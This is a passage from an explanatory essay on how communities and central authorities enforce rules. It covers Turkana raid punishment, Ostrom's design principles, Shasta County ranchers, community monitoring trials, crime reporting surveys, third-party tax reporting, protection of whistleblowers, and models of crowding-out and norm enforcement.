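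However, the analysis plots the number of failing homes against the logarithm of county size, and such a plot bends upwards even if monitoring works equally well everywhere. If one home in 200 fails in every county, counties with 2, 8, 32 and 128 homes have 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.64 failing homes on average. These sizes are equally spaced on a logarithmic scale, but each increase in failing homes is four times as large as the one before. Tchuente checked that the method doesn't find an equally sharp break in other variables, such as the share of non-profit homes, but those shares don't grow with the number of homes, so the check doesn't rule out this problem.

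Other results are harder to explain this way. In counties above the break, inspectors' findings varied more from home to home, and the change in faults per home between inspections was worse by about 0.6 than in smaller counties. But homes in large chains were more alike than those in small chains, the opposite of what the theory predicts. One federal regulator oversaw all of these homes, so the study does not compare central with local monitoring. At most, it suggests that homes in large counties do worse under the system they all share.

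### Hundreds of warriors without a police force

The Turkana herders of northern Kenya punish free-riders in groups far larger than any in a laboratory. *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* (Mathew and Boyd, 2011) examines a representative sample of 88 recent raids. Raiding parties had several hundred warriors, most of whom were neither related nor in daily contact. *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society* (Mathew, 2017) puts a warrior's chance of dying on a raid at roughly 1 percent, so each man has a strong reason to hang back and let others fight.

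Some Turkana men hung back or deserted, and their communities punished them with beatings and fines. The Turkana have no central government of their own to order such punishment. Mathew and Boyd also found that the norms of warfare benefited the whole ethnic group of about half a million people, at the expense of smaller groups within it.

Mathew argues that such a large society can enforce a norm without police because the punishing happens in small groups. Men born within four to seven years of each other form a close age group that herds, attends gatherings and goes on raids together, and a coward's age-mates punish him. In Vilela Mendes's terms, the age group provides clustering, since the punishers all know one another. The raiding party can grow to hundreds of men while the group that judges each man stays small.

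Shared rules about punishment support this system. Mathew read Turkana adults (38 to 70 for each set of stories) short invented stories about a warrior who sees another act like a coward. Listeners disapproved much more of a warrior who let the coward off than of one who punished him fairly. They disapproved even more of one who punished too harshly or punished an innocent man. They also thought it was wrong for a man to punish alone without consulting others, or to punish when he didn't belong to the group responsible for it.

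The Turkana also have a norm against retaliation. Listeners condemned a warrior more strongly for avenging a deserved punishment than an undeserved one. A punished coward who retaliates therefore risks the disapproval of people who weren't involved, which gives punishers some of the protection that the state gives an officer. How far people act on these norms is less certain. Mathew found no report of anyone punishing a man for failing to punish, and suggested that such failures might be rare or hard to spot, or that milder consequences might be enough.

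These arrangements fall between neighbours acting on their own and a tax-funded police force. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* (2026) calls this middle ground "partially institutionalised" commitment, in which organised outsiders punish those who break a commitment but may share little or none of the burden. Its example is the Turkana, who also have leaders for particular tasks. Mathew (2022), in the supplementary material from *Turkana warriors' call to arms*, uses warriors' accounts of 54 battles to describe how leaders and exhortation help to raise a raiding party of volunteers. So a society without a state can still have some authority, and the Turkana are a counterexample only to the claim that large groups need a permanent body of enforcers.

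The case also has features that make enforcement easier. Many people see a man run from a battle, while nobody sees a farmer bury a pipe to steal water. A raid is short, and everyone knows who took part. Cooperation in war may also be a special case if Choi and Bowles are right that it evolved alongside hostility to outsiders. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a 2020 review, similarly suggests that competition between groups could explain why people cooperate on large ventures such as warfare and irrigation, even though cooperation generally gets harder as groups grow.

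The evidence comes from men's accounts of raids, because researchers could not follow the raiding parties. According to the article's *Supporting Information*, Mathew spent nine and a half months in the area between 2008 and 2010 and interviewed nomadic herders who were visiting a market town. She worked there because the risk of raids in the surrounding settlements was high. Turkana age groups can punish a man who deserts a raid, but they and the neighbouring peoples who raid them have no power over each other. An authority that could punish raiders on both sides would provide a check on raiding that peer punishment within each group does not.

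## How do institutions join local monitoring to central sanctions?

Ostrom studied communities that dealt with most offences themselves but, unlike the Turkana, could take the rest to a higher body. *Governing the Commons* (1990), which includes her account of Alanya, compares pastures, forests, fisheries and canals that users had managed for generations with others where the users' arrangements had failed.

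### Ostrom's design principles

Ostrom first looked for specific rules that worked everywhere but found none, since a rule that protects an alpine meadow is no use on a canal. The communities that lasted did share eight general features, which she called *design principles*, and five of these concern enforcement.

In some communities that share land, the monitors are users or answer to the users. The villagers of Törbel, in the Swiss Alps, let a local official fine anyone who sent too many cows to the summer pasture and keep half the money. In Japanese villages studied by the political scientist Margaret McKean, mounted "detectives" patrolled the common land in pairs and could demand cash and saké from anyone they caught cutting grass or wood out of season. Violators supplied part of the monitors' pay, and a monitor who let his friends off had to answer to the other users.

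Penalties start small and grow. A Japanese villager might only have to give a bottle of saké for a first violation, but he could also lose his harvest, tools and horse until he paid the village a fine, and in extreme cases the village cut him off altogether. Ostrom argued that most people will keep a rule as long as they believe that others do. A small fine reminds a farmer who broke the rule in a bad year that monitors notice violations, while a large one might turn him against the rule. The small fine also reassures everyone else that they aren't the only ones obeying.

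Users also need a quick and cheap way to settle disputes. The farmers on Valencia's canals take disputes over water to a court that meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral. Its judges are the elected heads of the canals, and the head of the canal in question does not judge the case. The parties present their own cases, and the judges decide immediately.

The state has to recognise the users' right to organise, as Spain's constitution does for customary courts like Valencia's. *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management* (Cudney-Bueno and Basurto, 2009) describes commercial divers in the Gulf of California who lacked that backing. The divers agreed to close some reefs to fishing and monitored them themselves, and shellfish there increased. Boats from elsewhere then came to poach. The divers had no authority over the newcomers and got no effective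 help from the government, and their own cooperation broke down.

Large systems work in *nested* levels. For example, farmers on each side ditch choose their own guard, while a federation of ditches looks after the main canal. In the groundwater basins around Los Angeles, the pumpers negotiated how much each could take and had a court make the agreement binding. A court-appointed watermaster publishes what everyone pumped each year, so any pumper can check the others and take a violator back to court.

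Ostrom drew these principles from a modest number of cases, several of which she chose because they had lasted. Villagers who trust one another may find it easier to organise patrols and to spare the pasture, so comparing cases can't show how much the patrols contributed. Experiments can test some of the principles. *Learning from regulatory failure* describes one in which university students shared a scarce resource in a simulated foraging task, after starting out under different kinds of regulation. Some groups received guidance based on Ostrom's principles for restorative justice, which aims to bring violators back into line rather than simply hurt them. The guidance helped inexperienced groups create "wiser enforcement systems", in the words of the paper's title.

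### Trespassing cattle in Shasta County

Neighbours can also work out an unwritten order of escalation. In *Order without Law* (1991), the legal scholar Robert Ellickson described how ranchers and other landowners in Shasta County, California, dealt with cattle that strayed onto someone else's land.

Most people put up with minor damage and kept rough track of who owed whom a favour. A landowner who found stray cattle would telephone their owner, and might feed the animals for weeks without asking for money. If the owner kept letting his cattle wander, the neighbours gossiped about him. If that failed, the landowner warned him that something might happen to the animals, and then perhaps drove them somewhere far away or, in extreme cases, injured or killed one.

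People usually complained to county officials only after these steps. They could also ask the county to declare the area "closed range", which made cattle owners liable for trespass damage even if they had been careful. They claimed money late in a dispute and sued last. The disputes that got this far mostly involved people who didn't care what the neighbours thought of them, including a rancher whose large herds wandered over many properties.

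Telephoning a neighbour before suing him makes sense because a call costs nothing and is enough if he forgot to mend a fence, while a lawsuit can cost more than the damage and end a friendship. A landowner who has already tried everything else can also show other neighbours that he was patient, which makes them more likely to side with him. The county's officials and courts hear only the few cases that neighbours could not settle.

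Ellickson found that the norms of Shasta's residents owed little to the law, which many of them got wrong. They commonly believed that a motorist who hits a cow on open range always has to pay for the cow. So fear of a verdict can't explain much of the everyday order. But Shasta's ranchers expected to live beside each other for decades, and their private enforcement included illegally killing livestock. A timid landowner or a newcomer without friends would have found it much harder to do that.

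### Forests in Ethiopia and a trial in six countries

In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (2010), Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld studied what makes local monitoring work among 49 groups in Ethiopia. Each group had the right to use a stretch of forest as long as its members looked after it. Group members played a public goods game in which they stated how much they would contribute for each amount a partner might contribute. Those who gave more when the partner gave more are *conditional cooperators*.

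About a third of the players were conditional cooperators, who cooperate when others do, but the share varied widely between groups. Forests were in better condition where it was higher. Surveys suggested that patrols were a main reason, since conditional cooperators enforced cooperation by spending their own time on monitoring. Few experiments link behaviour in a game to the state of a real forest. The link is a correlation, though, and people might also learn from having a healthy forest that cooperation is worthwhile.

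Rustagi's later study, *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital*, narrows down the explanation by comparing types of trees. Cattle eat young broadleaf trees but avoid conifers, so if enforcement protects the forest, its effects should appear on broadleaf trees. Rustagi found effects on broadleaf trees, strongest for the species that cattle damage most easily, and none on conifers. Better soil would probably have increased the number of young trees of both kinds. Rustagi attributes the gains to civic-minded members who enforced the rules, and concludes that a community needs both formal rules and people willing to uphold them.

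Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021), in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, tested whether governments and charities can start such monitoring where it doesn't exist. They ran randomised trials in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda, introducing monitoring in 400 communities and comparing them with 347 others. Purohit summarises the design.

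| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water | Pollution by people and industry | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Cutting by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

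In each country, the organisers trained local monitors and paid them to report on the resource for at least a year. Residents learned the results from posters, leaflets or meetings. Monitoring reduced resource use and raised people's knowledge and satisfaction, all by what Slough and colleagues call "modest amounts". The effects were largest where depletion was worst. Attitudes to conservation improved in Liberia but worsened in Peru, so the average effect on attitudes was close to zero.

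The organisers added no new penalties, so information alone had a modest effect. Villagers may have used what they learned to put pressure on one another, or they may not have known before how fast the forest was shrinking. In Goeschl's laboratory game, by contrast, monitoring without a credible punishment achieved nothing. A forest user in Liberia can confront a neighbour who cuts too much, but an indigenous community in Peru needs the state to stop loggers from outside.

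In all of the six countries except Brazil, at least 80 percent of the chosen communities monitored in every quarter. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* reports that communities were less likely to take up monitoring if their leaders or residents had trouble coordinating. Groundwater levels also can't be seen without an instrument. The trial lasted about a year, so it doesn't show whether monitors carry on when the payments stop.

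### How often victims call the police

Police forces depend on reports far more than a village does. In the United States, the National Crime Victimization Survey asks a large sample of people whether they have been victims of a crime and whether the police learned of it. According to *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025), the police learned of 48 percent of violent crimes and 30 percent of property crimes that year. These are the latest published shares, since *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives only the number of crimes, and the full results are due in 2027.

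The survey has also changed. In 2024, half of the households answered the old questions and half answered a new version, which uncovered more crime. The gap was generally larger for crimes that victims often keep from the police (Asher 2026, *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*). The table compares the two versions, using figures from Tapp and Coen and from Truman and Tapp.

| Crime | Share that reached the police, 2024 (old questions) | Extra crimes the new questions found |
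|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 75% | +42% |
| Robbery | 73% | −2% |
| Aggravated assault | 69% | −3% |
| Burglary or trespassing | 41% | +16% |
| Simple assault | 40% | +30% |
| Other theft | 25% | +31% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 24% | +62% |

All the crimes except car theft fit the pattern, so the true shares are probably lower than the published ones. If the police heard about none of the extra violent crimes, they would know of about 39 percent of violent crimes instead of 48. Single rows are less reliable than the totals because the sample was half its usual size. The share for robbery rose from 42 to 73 percent in one year and the share for rape or sexual assault fell from 46 to 24, and behaviour is unlikely to have changed that fast.

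Serious violent crimes are more likely to be reported to the police than less serious ones, with the important exception of rape. This suits a division of labour, like that among Shasta's ranchers, in which people settle small matters themselves and take the rest to the state. *Victimizations Not Reported to the Police, 2006-2010* (Langton, Berzofsky and colleagues, 2012) used the survey to examine why victims didn't report crimes. For violent crimes, the most common reason, at 34 percent, was that the victim had dealt with the matter in another way, such as telling a manager or a teacher. Another 18 percent thought the crime wasn't important enough to report. For property crimes, the most common reason, at 36 percent, was that the police would not or could not help.

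Victims who don't report a crime are most likely to cite fear when the danger is greatest. Among those who did not report being injured by an armed offender, 42 percent said they were afraid of reprisal or of getting the offender into trouble. The figure was 38 percent for violence by a partner. These answers combine two motives, since a woman who doesn't want her husband in prison isn't necessarily afraid of him, but in both cases the police don't hear from the victim. Victims and witnesses were also less likely to report violent crimes by someone the victim knew well, such as a neighbour or a colleague. They did not report 62 percent of these crimes, compared with 51 percent of those by strangers.

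Distrust of the police can grow quickly. Among victims who did not report a violent crime, the share who said this was because the police would not or could not help rose from 7 percent in 2005 to 20 percent in 2010. In New York City, a study by the criminologist Min Xie found that the share of violent crimes that victims reported fell from 49 percent in the late 1990s to 35 percent in the early 2020s, according to Vital City's *Crime Victims Can Help Point the Way Forward*. Over the same period, the share of non-reporting victims who said the police wouldn't help rose from 7 to 16 percent. Crime in the city also fell a great deal, so these changes might partly reflect a different mix of crimes.

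Low reporting limits deterrence. Suppose the police hear about 30 percent of thefts and solve 15 percent of those. A thief's chance of getting caught for any one theft is then 0.30 × 0.15, or 4.5 percent. Doubling the share that victims report would raise that chance as much as doubling the share that detectives solve, if the extra reports were as easy to solve.

### Tax reports from employers and banks

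Tax agencies have solved much of the problem by collecting reports from parties who have no reason to protect the taxpayer. Employers report what they paid each worker, and banks report how much interest each customer earned. Economists call this *third-party reporting*.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, measured the effect of third-party reporting in Denmark. They selected more than 40,000 taxpayers, and the tax agency thoroughly audited a random half of them. These taxpayers had failed to declare about 0.3 percent of the income that third parties reported and about 42 percent of their other income. Overall evasion was about 2 percent, because third parties reported nearly all Danish income.

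The following year, the agency sent letters to a random selection of taxpayers threatening an audit. Recipients declared more of the income that only they could report. The letters made no difference to income that third parties had reported, since there was almost nothing left to hide. Much of the honest reporting in Denmark therefore came from a lack of opportunity to cheat, although people with self-reported income, many of them self-employed, may also differ from employees in other ways. The 42 percent figure is probably too low, since auditors can also miss cash payments.

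The pattern is the same in the United States. For tax years 2014 to 2016, the IRS estimated that people misreported about 1 percent of income that an employer had reported and withheld tax from, and 55 percent of income that nobody else had reported.

Employers could agree with their workers to hide part of the wages from the tax agency. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016), in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, argue that this gets harder as a firm grows, because any one worker can reveal the secret after a quarrel or in the hope of a reward. Suppose each worker independently has a 2 percent chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that nobody does is 96 percent in a firm with two workers (0.98²), 82 percent with ten, and 13 percent with a hundred. A large firm also can't run its payroll without written records, which are what the agency needs. Unlike monitoring by neighbours, which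 tends to weaken as a society grows, monitoring by workers gets stronger as firms grow.

### Paying customers to report shops

A shop's customers know what they spent there, but few have any reason to tell the tax agency. In 2007, the Brazilian state of São Paulo began paying them to help report sales. Shoppers could give their taxpayer number at the till, and the shop then had to send the receipt to the state. The shoppers received lottery tickets and part of the tax back. They could also check online whether the shop had filed their receipts, and complain if it hadn't.

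Naritomi (2019), in *Consumers as Tax Auditors*, compared retailers with wholesalers, who don't sell to the public. Retailers' reported sales rose by at least 21 percent over four years, and the state gained revenue even after paying consumers' rewards. The increase was larger for shops with many customers, as the argument about large firms would predict, since each customer is a possible complainant.

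A shop can offer customers more to go without a receipt than the state offers them to get one. If the tax on a purchase is 18 reais and the customer's reward is 5, a discount of 6 for going without a receipt leaves both the shop and the customer better off. But the shop would have to make this offer to hundreds of strangers, any of whom could take the discount and complain anyway. A builder who does one large job for one customer runs much less risk, so these rewards will probably curb cash work on houses less than cash sales in shops.

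### Police who asked residents for help

Community policing tries to get information from residents by building trust instead of paying them. Officers patrol on foot, hold meetings and work with residents on the problems they raise. EGAP, the research network behind the trial of community monitoring, organised a similar set of trials of community policing, and Blair, Weinstein and colleagues (2021) reported the results in *Community policing does not build citizen trust in police or reduce crime in the Global South*.

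Researchers randomly chose which areas in Brazil, Colombia, Liberia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Uganda would get community policing, and surveyed more than 18,000 residents. People noticed the patrols and meetings, but they didn't come to trust the police more or give them more information, and crime did not fall. The average effects were close to zero, and because six police forces took part, one badly run site can't explain the result.

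Blair and colleagues point to three problems. Police commanders often did not prioritise the programme. Forces kept transferring officers and their superiors, so residents who had got to know an officer had to start again with a new one. And officers lacked the money, vehicles and staff to follow up on what residents told them. The first two are failures of accountability in Ostrom's sense, because the officers' careers depended on their superiors and not on the people at the meetings.

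The trial tested what existing police forces could do with their existing budgets, so it doesn't show that community policing can't work anywhere. But most governments would be able to try much the same thing. The community monitors in the earlier trial had an easier job because they could give residents complete information, such as how much forest had been lost, whereas police still have to build a case after a resident names a burglar.

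### Protecting people who report

Anonymity protects people who report violations only if the offender can't work out who they are. If only one neighbour saw a man smash a gate, and the police arrive the next morning, he will know who reported him even if the police never mention a name.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, analysed this problem and concluded that an authority's actions should not depend too closely on the reports it receives. Suppose the gate-smasher thinks there is a 30 percent chance that his neighbour will report him. If the police come only after a report, he can be certain after a visit that he was reported. If they also visit 30 percent of the time without a report, a visit raises his suspicion only to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30), or 59 percent. This protects the neighbour, but the police make some wasted trips. Random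 inspections, such as audits or satellite alerts, therefore also give informers cover.

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, a telephone survey of workers at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Under ordinary questioning, 1.5 percent of workers reported physical harassment and 1.8 percent reported sexual harassment. Another version of the survey recorded a random share of workers as having complained, whatever they had answered, so a supervisor who saw a complaint could not be sure the worker had made it. This method raised the reporting rates by 290 and 271 percent, respectively.

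The researchers can still work out the true total because they know how many complaints they added. If a survey turns one "no" in five into a complaint, and 24.8 percent of the records show a complaint, the true rate is (24.8 − 20) / 80, or 6 percent. This is enough to show that a particular floor of the factory has a problem, but a single record can't justify dismissing a supervisor, so the employer still has to investigate.

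Some people can't hide from those they report. New York City pays people a quarter of the fine when they film a truck that idles for more than three minutes, and some of them say that drivers have threatened or attacked them. Employers and banks need less protection because the law obliges them to report on everyone, so people have little reason to take a report personally. Similarly, a canal guard who has to send in the whole attendance list can tell an absent farmer that he had no choice.

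### False and malicious reports

Anonymity also protects liars, and even a true report can be malicious. The historian Reinhard Mann studied a sample of the Düsseldorf files of the Gestapo, Nazi Germany's secret police. Of 213 cases involving a denunciation by a member of the public, he attributed 80 to private conflicts, such as quarrels with neighbours or relatives, and 50 to loyalty to the regime. He could find no motive in the remaining 83. The Gestapo had little reason to protect people from unfounded accusations, and many Germans used it to act on personal grudges.

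An authority with better intentions can ask for more than one report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 households skip the digging and that each household has five neighbours who might report it. Each neighbour independently has a 30 percent chance of reporting an absentee household and a 2 percent chance of reporting an innocent one, by mistake or out of spite.

| Reports needed | Absentees accused (of 10) | Innocent households accused (of 90) | Share of the accused who are innocent |
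|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8.3 | 8.6 | 51% |
| Two | 4.7 | 0.3 | 7% |

If one report is enough for a fine, half of the accused have done nothing wrong, even though each neighbour is quite reliable. Requiring a second report removes nearly all of these mistakes but also lets more than half of the absentees escape. The authority can accept this when the gain from breaking the rule is small, as with a missed day of digging. With a fine of 200 coins, the expected sanction is still more than 90 coins, against a gain of 10. In van Miltenburg's laboratory game, requiring agreement failed when information was poor, but players there had to pay to punish. Reporting is less of a burden, so the threshold is easier to reach.

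The calculation fails if the reporters talk to each other. Two brothers who share a grudge are no more convincing than one, and gossip can turn a single mistake into five matching reports. Reports from people who don't know one another, or from different kinds of source, are stronger evidence.

An authority doesn't have to trust the person who reports a violation if records or video can confirm the report. The tax agency can compare an employer's figures with the worker's return, and São Paulo can compare a customer's receipt with the shop's filing. New York asks for a video that shows the truck, its number plate and the time. Reports of behaviour that leaves no trace are harder to handle. If an authority treats them as a reason to investigate rather than as proof, it does less harm when they are wrong.

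Penalties for false reports help only when the authority can tell a lie from a mistake. If it fines everyone whose report it can't confirm, an honest witness who saw the gate-smasher only from a distance won't come forward. The small communities Ostrom studied have an advantage here, because local judges usually know which parties have been feuding for years.

### What happens after a report

People stop reporting offences when their reports lead to nothing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a police station can follow up 30 cases a month and that residents keep reporting only while at least half of their reports are followed up. The station will then receive about 60 reports a month, even if there are 200 offences. A publicity campaign might raise the number to 120, but the station could then follow up only a quarter of them, and reports would fall back to 60 or below. This would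 explain why the officers in the six-country trial gained nothing by holding more meetings.

A station can escape from this only by following up more cases, which extra staff would allow, or by receiving fewer small ones. For that, neighbours need somewhere else to take small cases, such as a canal court or a manager, so that officials have time for those that nobody local can handle. Some of the unreported cases in the American survey are harmless because they were handled elsewhere, as when a teacher settles a fight between two pupils. The police should worry about the victims who didn't report because they were afraid or had given up on the police.

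Police misconduct may also discourage people from reporting crime. In *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community*, Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2016) estimated that Milwaukee residents made about 22,000 fewer emergency calls in the year after a newspaper revealed that officers had beaten Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man. Most of the drop was in Black neighbourhoods. Zoorob (2020) reanalysed the data and argued that the result depended on one unusual week at the end of the data, 47 weeks after the story broke. Desmond and his colleagues disputed this.

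Whether people report a violation also depends on what the authority will do to the offender. A parent whose son has stolen a bicycle may tell a police officer who will make him return it, but not one who will send him to prison. Ostrom's graduated sanctions therefore improve detection as well as fairness. If the village fines a household 1,000 coins for missed digging, as Becker's calculation might imply it should, the neighbours may pretend they didn't notice who was absent.

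## Does central enforcement weaken or strengthen peer enforcement?

Neighbours who pretend not to notice when a farmer misses a day of digging are reacting to the authority as well as to the farmer. Economists have described three ways people react to a central authority. An outside rule can make people less willing to restrain themselves for the group's sake. A conviction can strengthen neighbours' own sanctions because they learn whom to avoid. And when most people break a law, witnesses may not call the police because they are breaking it too.

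### Firewood in rural Colombia

Economists call it *crowding-out* when an outside reward or rule weakens people's own reasons for doing the right thing. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee found, for example, that Swiss residents were about twice as willing to accept nuclear waste in their community when nobody offered them compensation.

Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, tested whether a weakly enforced government rule has a similar effect. In 1998 they worked with 112 villagers in three areas of Colombia where people depend on local forests or mangroves. The villagers were in groups of eight, and each decided how many months a year, from zero to eight, to spend collecting firewood. Collecting more firewood earned the collector more money but made the water dirtier for everybody. Participants earned slightly more than a day's minimum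 wage on average.

A group earned the most if everyone collected for one month. Purely selfish players would have collected for six months each and earned 24 percent of that maximum. After 8 to 11 rounds without talking, nine groups could talk for three minutes between rounds. The other five groups faced a rule that nobody should collect for more than one month. Each player had a one in 16 chance of being audited in each round, and an audited violator lost 100 points for each extra month.

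This was a weak deterrent. If everybody else kept to one month, a player who collected for a second month earned 43 extra points and faced an expected sanction of only 6.25. Obeying would have been worthwhile only if each player had more than a 43 percent chance of being audited. But the rule should still have reduced collecting a little, because selfish players would have cut back from six months to five and earned 73 percent more.

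The table compares the last three rounds before the change with the last three rounds after it.

| Change | Months before | Months after | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with audits | 4.13 | 4.13 | 403 | 366 |
| Talking between rounds | 4.40 | 3.54 | 369 | 470 |

The rule worked at first. In the first three rounds under it, players collected for 2.60 months and earned 537 points. They returned to their earlier behavior as they learned how rarely violations were penalized.

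The average stayed at 4.13 months, but players showed less restraint. Cardenas and colleagues compared each choice with the one that would have earned that player the most, given what the others did. Players collected for 3.5 months less than this selfish choice before the rule, but only 1.7 months less by the end. The selfish choice had fallen by almost two months, mainly because of the fines, but players' restraint fell by just as much and cancelled the benefit.

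Members of one of the five regulated groups became more restrained under the rule and earned 641 points a round by the end. Earnings in the other four groups fell from 373 to 296, and their members were behaving almost exactly as selfish players would.

The experiment had only five groups, which is thin evidence for a general law. The fines also explain about half of the fall in average earnings, since a player who collected for 4.13 months could expect to lose about 20 points a round. No group continued under the old conditions for comparison. The regulated players could neither talk nor punish one another, so the experiment measured whether regulation reduced their restraint, not whether it reduced peer punishment. Villagers who could shame someone for cutting too much wood might have made better use of the same rule.

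Later experiments suggest that crowding-out is not inevitable. Moros, Vélez and colleagues (2022) gave farmers in rural Colombia temporary payments for conservation. When the payments ended, contributions fell no lower than their earlier level. In a laboratory experiment, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, found that paying people made them more likely to report lawbreaking by their organisation, without much reducing the influence of other people's approval. Both studies used rewards, though, whereas the firewood collectors faced a penalty that was rarely imposed and could see from each round's total that others were ignoring the rule.

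Central punishment can also make peer punishment less useful. *Authority or Autonomy* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2022) simulated groups of ten who face a shared danger, such as a flood, and lose everything unless a set number of them (three, five or seven) contribute to the defence. Central and peer punishment each raised cooperation, but peer punishment added less when central punishment was severe, however great the danger. Severe peer punishment reduced the benefit of central punishment only when the group needed seven contributors. Groups with a weak central punisher sometimes cooperated less than groups with peer punishment alone. This effect differs from the one in Colombia because the simulated players copy successful strategies and have no goodwill to lose. Peer punishment adds less here because it can't deter free-riders whom the authority has already deterred.

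### What a conviction tells the neighbours

A court can also make neighbours' sanctions more effective. In *The Complementarity between Community and Government in Enforcing Norms and Contracts* (Jackson and Xing 2019), a household can get some goods and services from neighbours on trust and buy others on a market, where the government enforces contracts. The market has more specialists, so it produces things at lower cost. Neighbours stop helping anyone who cheats one of them. If the government catches someone cheating on the market, he is penalised and his name becomes public, so his neighbours can cut him off too.

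In a hypothetical example, a trader can gain 100 coins by breaking a contract, and the fine is 150. The government has to catch more than two-thirds of cheats to deter him. If a conviction also loses him his neighbours' help, worth 120 coins, catching 38 percent is enough. Nagin's explanation adds this informal sanction to the deterrence condition. The neighbours add to the penalty after the state detects the violation.

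However, neighbours can keep each other honest only if they have something to withhold from anyone who cheats. As government enforcement becomes cheaper, households in the model shift more business to the market. Below a certain amount of exchange between neighbours, losing the community's help is too small a threat to prevent cheating, and that exchange stops abruptly. Cheap and effective courts can therefore make the community redundant. If courts are very expensive, the market disappears and neighbours trade only with each other. A mixture of the two works best over a wide range of costs in between.

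Jackson and Xing found that countries with stronger rule of law tend to have higher national income, and that this link is closer where people feel they can count on their community. They don't claim that these relationships are causal.

False convictions can lead neighbours to stop shunning the people courts convict. Suppose that 5 traders in 100 cheat, and that the courts convict 40 percent of the cheats and 1 percent of the honest traders. About two-thirds of convicts are then guilty, so it makes sense to avoid them. If corrupt officials instead convict 10 percent of honest traders, only 17 percent of convicts are guilty, and neighbours have much less reason to avoid them. In Jackson and Xing's model, neighbours stop ostracising convicts once corruption passes a certain point, so a small increase in corruption can cause enforcement to collapse suddenly.

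False accusations do harm even before that point. People have less reason to protect their reputation if they expect to lose it whatever they do. Jackson and Xing cite Pettit and Western's estimate that nearly 60 percent of African American men who had not finished high school had been to prison by age 35, and argue that, from an early age, such odds lower the value of belonging to a community.

### Laws that most people break

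Authorities rely heavily on tips. In 2014 data from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, tips first exposed 42 percent of frauds, while law enforcement first detected 2 percent. In *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, Acemoglu and Jackson (2017) studied what happens to such tips when a law conflicts with what most people do.

In their model, each person chooses how far to go in some harmful behaviour, such as hiding income from the tax agency, and then works with a randomly chosen partner. A law sets a limit. The government sees only a few partnerships, but anyone who obeys the law can report a partner who breaks it. The partner then pays a fine and has to cut back to the legal limit. People who obey have two reasons to report, because the behaviour harms them and partners work together more easily when they behave alike. A lawbreaker can't report, because an investigation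 would expose him as well.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, breaking the law earns 50 coins and the fine is 200. The government sees 2 percent of violations itself, and everybody who obeys the law reports a lawbreaking partner. If 10 percent of people break the law, a lawbreaker faces a 90 percent chance of a fine, or an expected sanction of 180 coins. If 90 percent break it, the chance falls to 12 percent and the expected sanction to 24 coins. Breaking the law becomes profitable once more than about 77 percent of people do it. Two otherwise identical societies, with the same law, fine and police, can therefore differ in whether most people obey the law.

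A stricter law can make matters worse, because it turns more people into lawbreakers who can't report anyone. Raising the fine slightly reduces the number of lawbreakers, but those who remain break the law by more, because they are the people most inclined to the behaviour and each prefers to act like the partners who won't report him.

The speed of a change in the law can also affect whether people report violations. Suppose that shops and their suppliers all leave a third of their sales off the books, and a new law suddenly requires new businesses to declare everything. An established supplier, who is still held to the old standard, could report a new shop. But if the shop had to keep honest books, they would no longer match his own, so he says nothing. New shops expect this and ignore the law. Acemoglu and Jackson prove that reaching the same strict law in small steps can lead to full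 compliance, because each generation has to differ only slightly from the one before. Their proof covers cases where people care a great deal about matching their partners and the government detects few violations on its own.

Acemoglu and Jackson give smoking bans as an example of gradual change, since the bans began in public places such as restaurants and later reached shared and private offices. Civil rights laws in the American South are a harder case for gradualism, because they clashed with local norms and yet Acemoglu and Jackson credit federal enforcement with transforming those norms. This can happen in their model because a large enough increase in fines or public detection leaves obedience as the only stable outcome.

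One unpopular law can also weaken others. Someone who uses an illegal drug may avoid calling the police even after a burglary. Acemoglu and Jackson suggest that decriminalising common minor offences would make people in inner cities more willing to help the police with serious ones. This contradicts the broken windows theory, which calls for strict enforcement against small offences, but they base it on a model they have not tested.

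The model also leaves out retaliation against people who report. In its basic version, anyone who obeys the law therefore always gains by reporting a lawbreaking partner. But some victims in the American crime survey kept quiet because they were afraid.

### Why an officer bothers to punish

Jackson and Xing model the government as a budget, so more spending catches more cheats. But officers also need a reason to act, and neighbours can weaken that reason. Acemoglu and Wolitzky examine this in a model of a group of producers and enforcers. In each round, producers decide how much to contribute to the group. An enforcer can then punish a producer who contributed too little, which lowers his own immediate payoff. In the basic version, he receives no salary but benefits from the producers' contributions like every other member.

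Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that when enforcers are effective enough, a one-time penalty sustains more cooperation than any other arrangement. The enforcer punishes the offender, and then everyone, including the offender, returns to normal. The producers do nothing to the offender themselves. The enforcer punishes because the producers will stop contributing for good if he doesn't.

Let *x* be the contribution of each of *k* producers, and let *f*(*x*) be the benefit that each contribution gives every other member. A penalty that costs the enforcer *y* takes *g*(*y*) from the offender, and δ is the weight people give to the next round compared with this one. The highest contribution that a single enforcer can sustain in this way satisfies two conditions:

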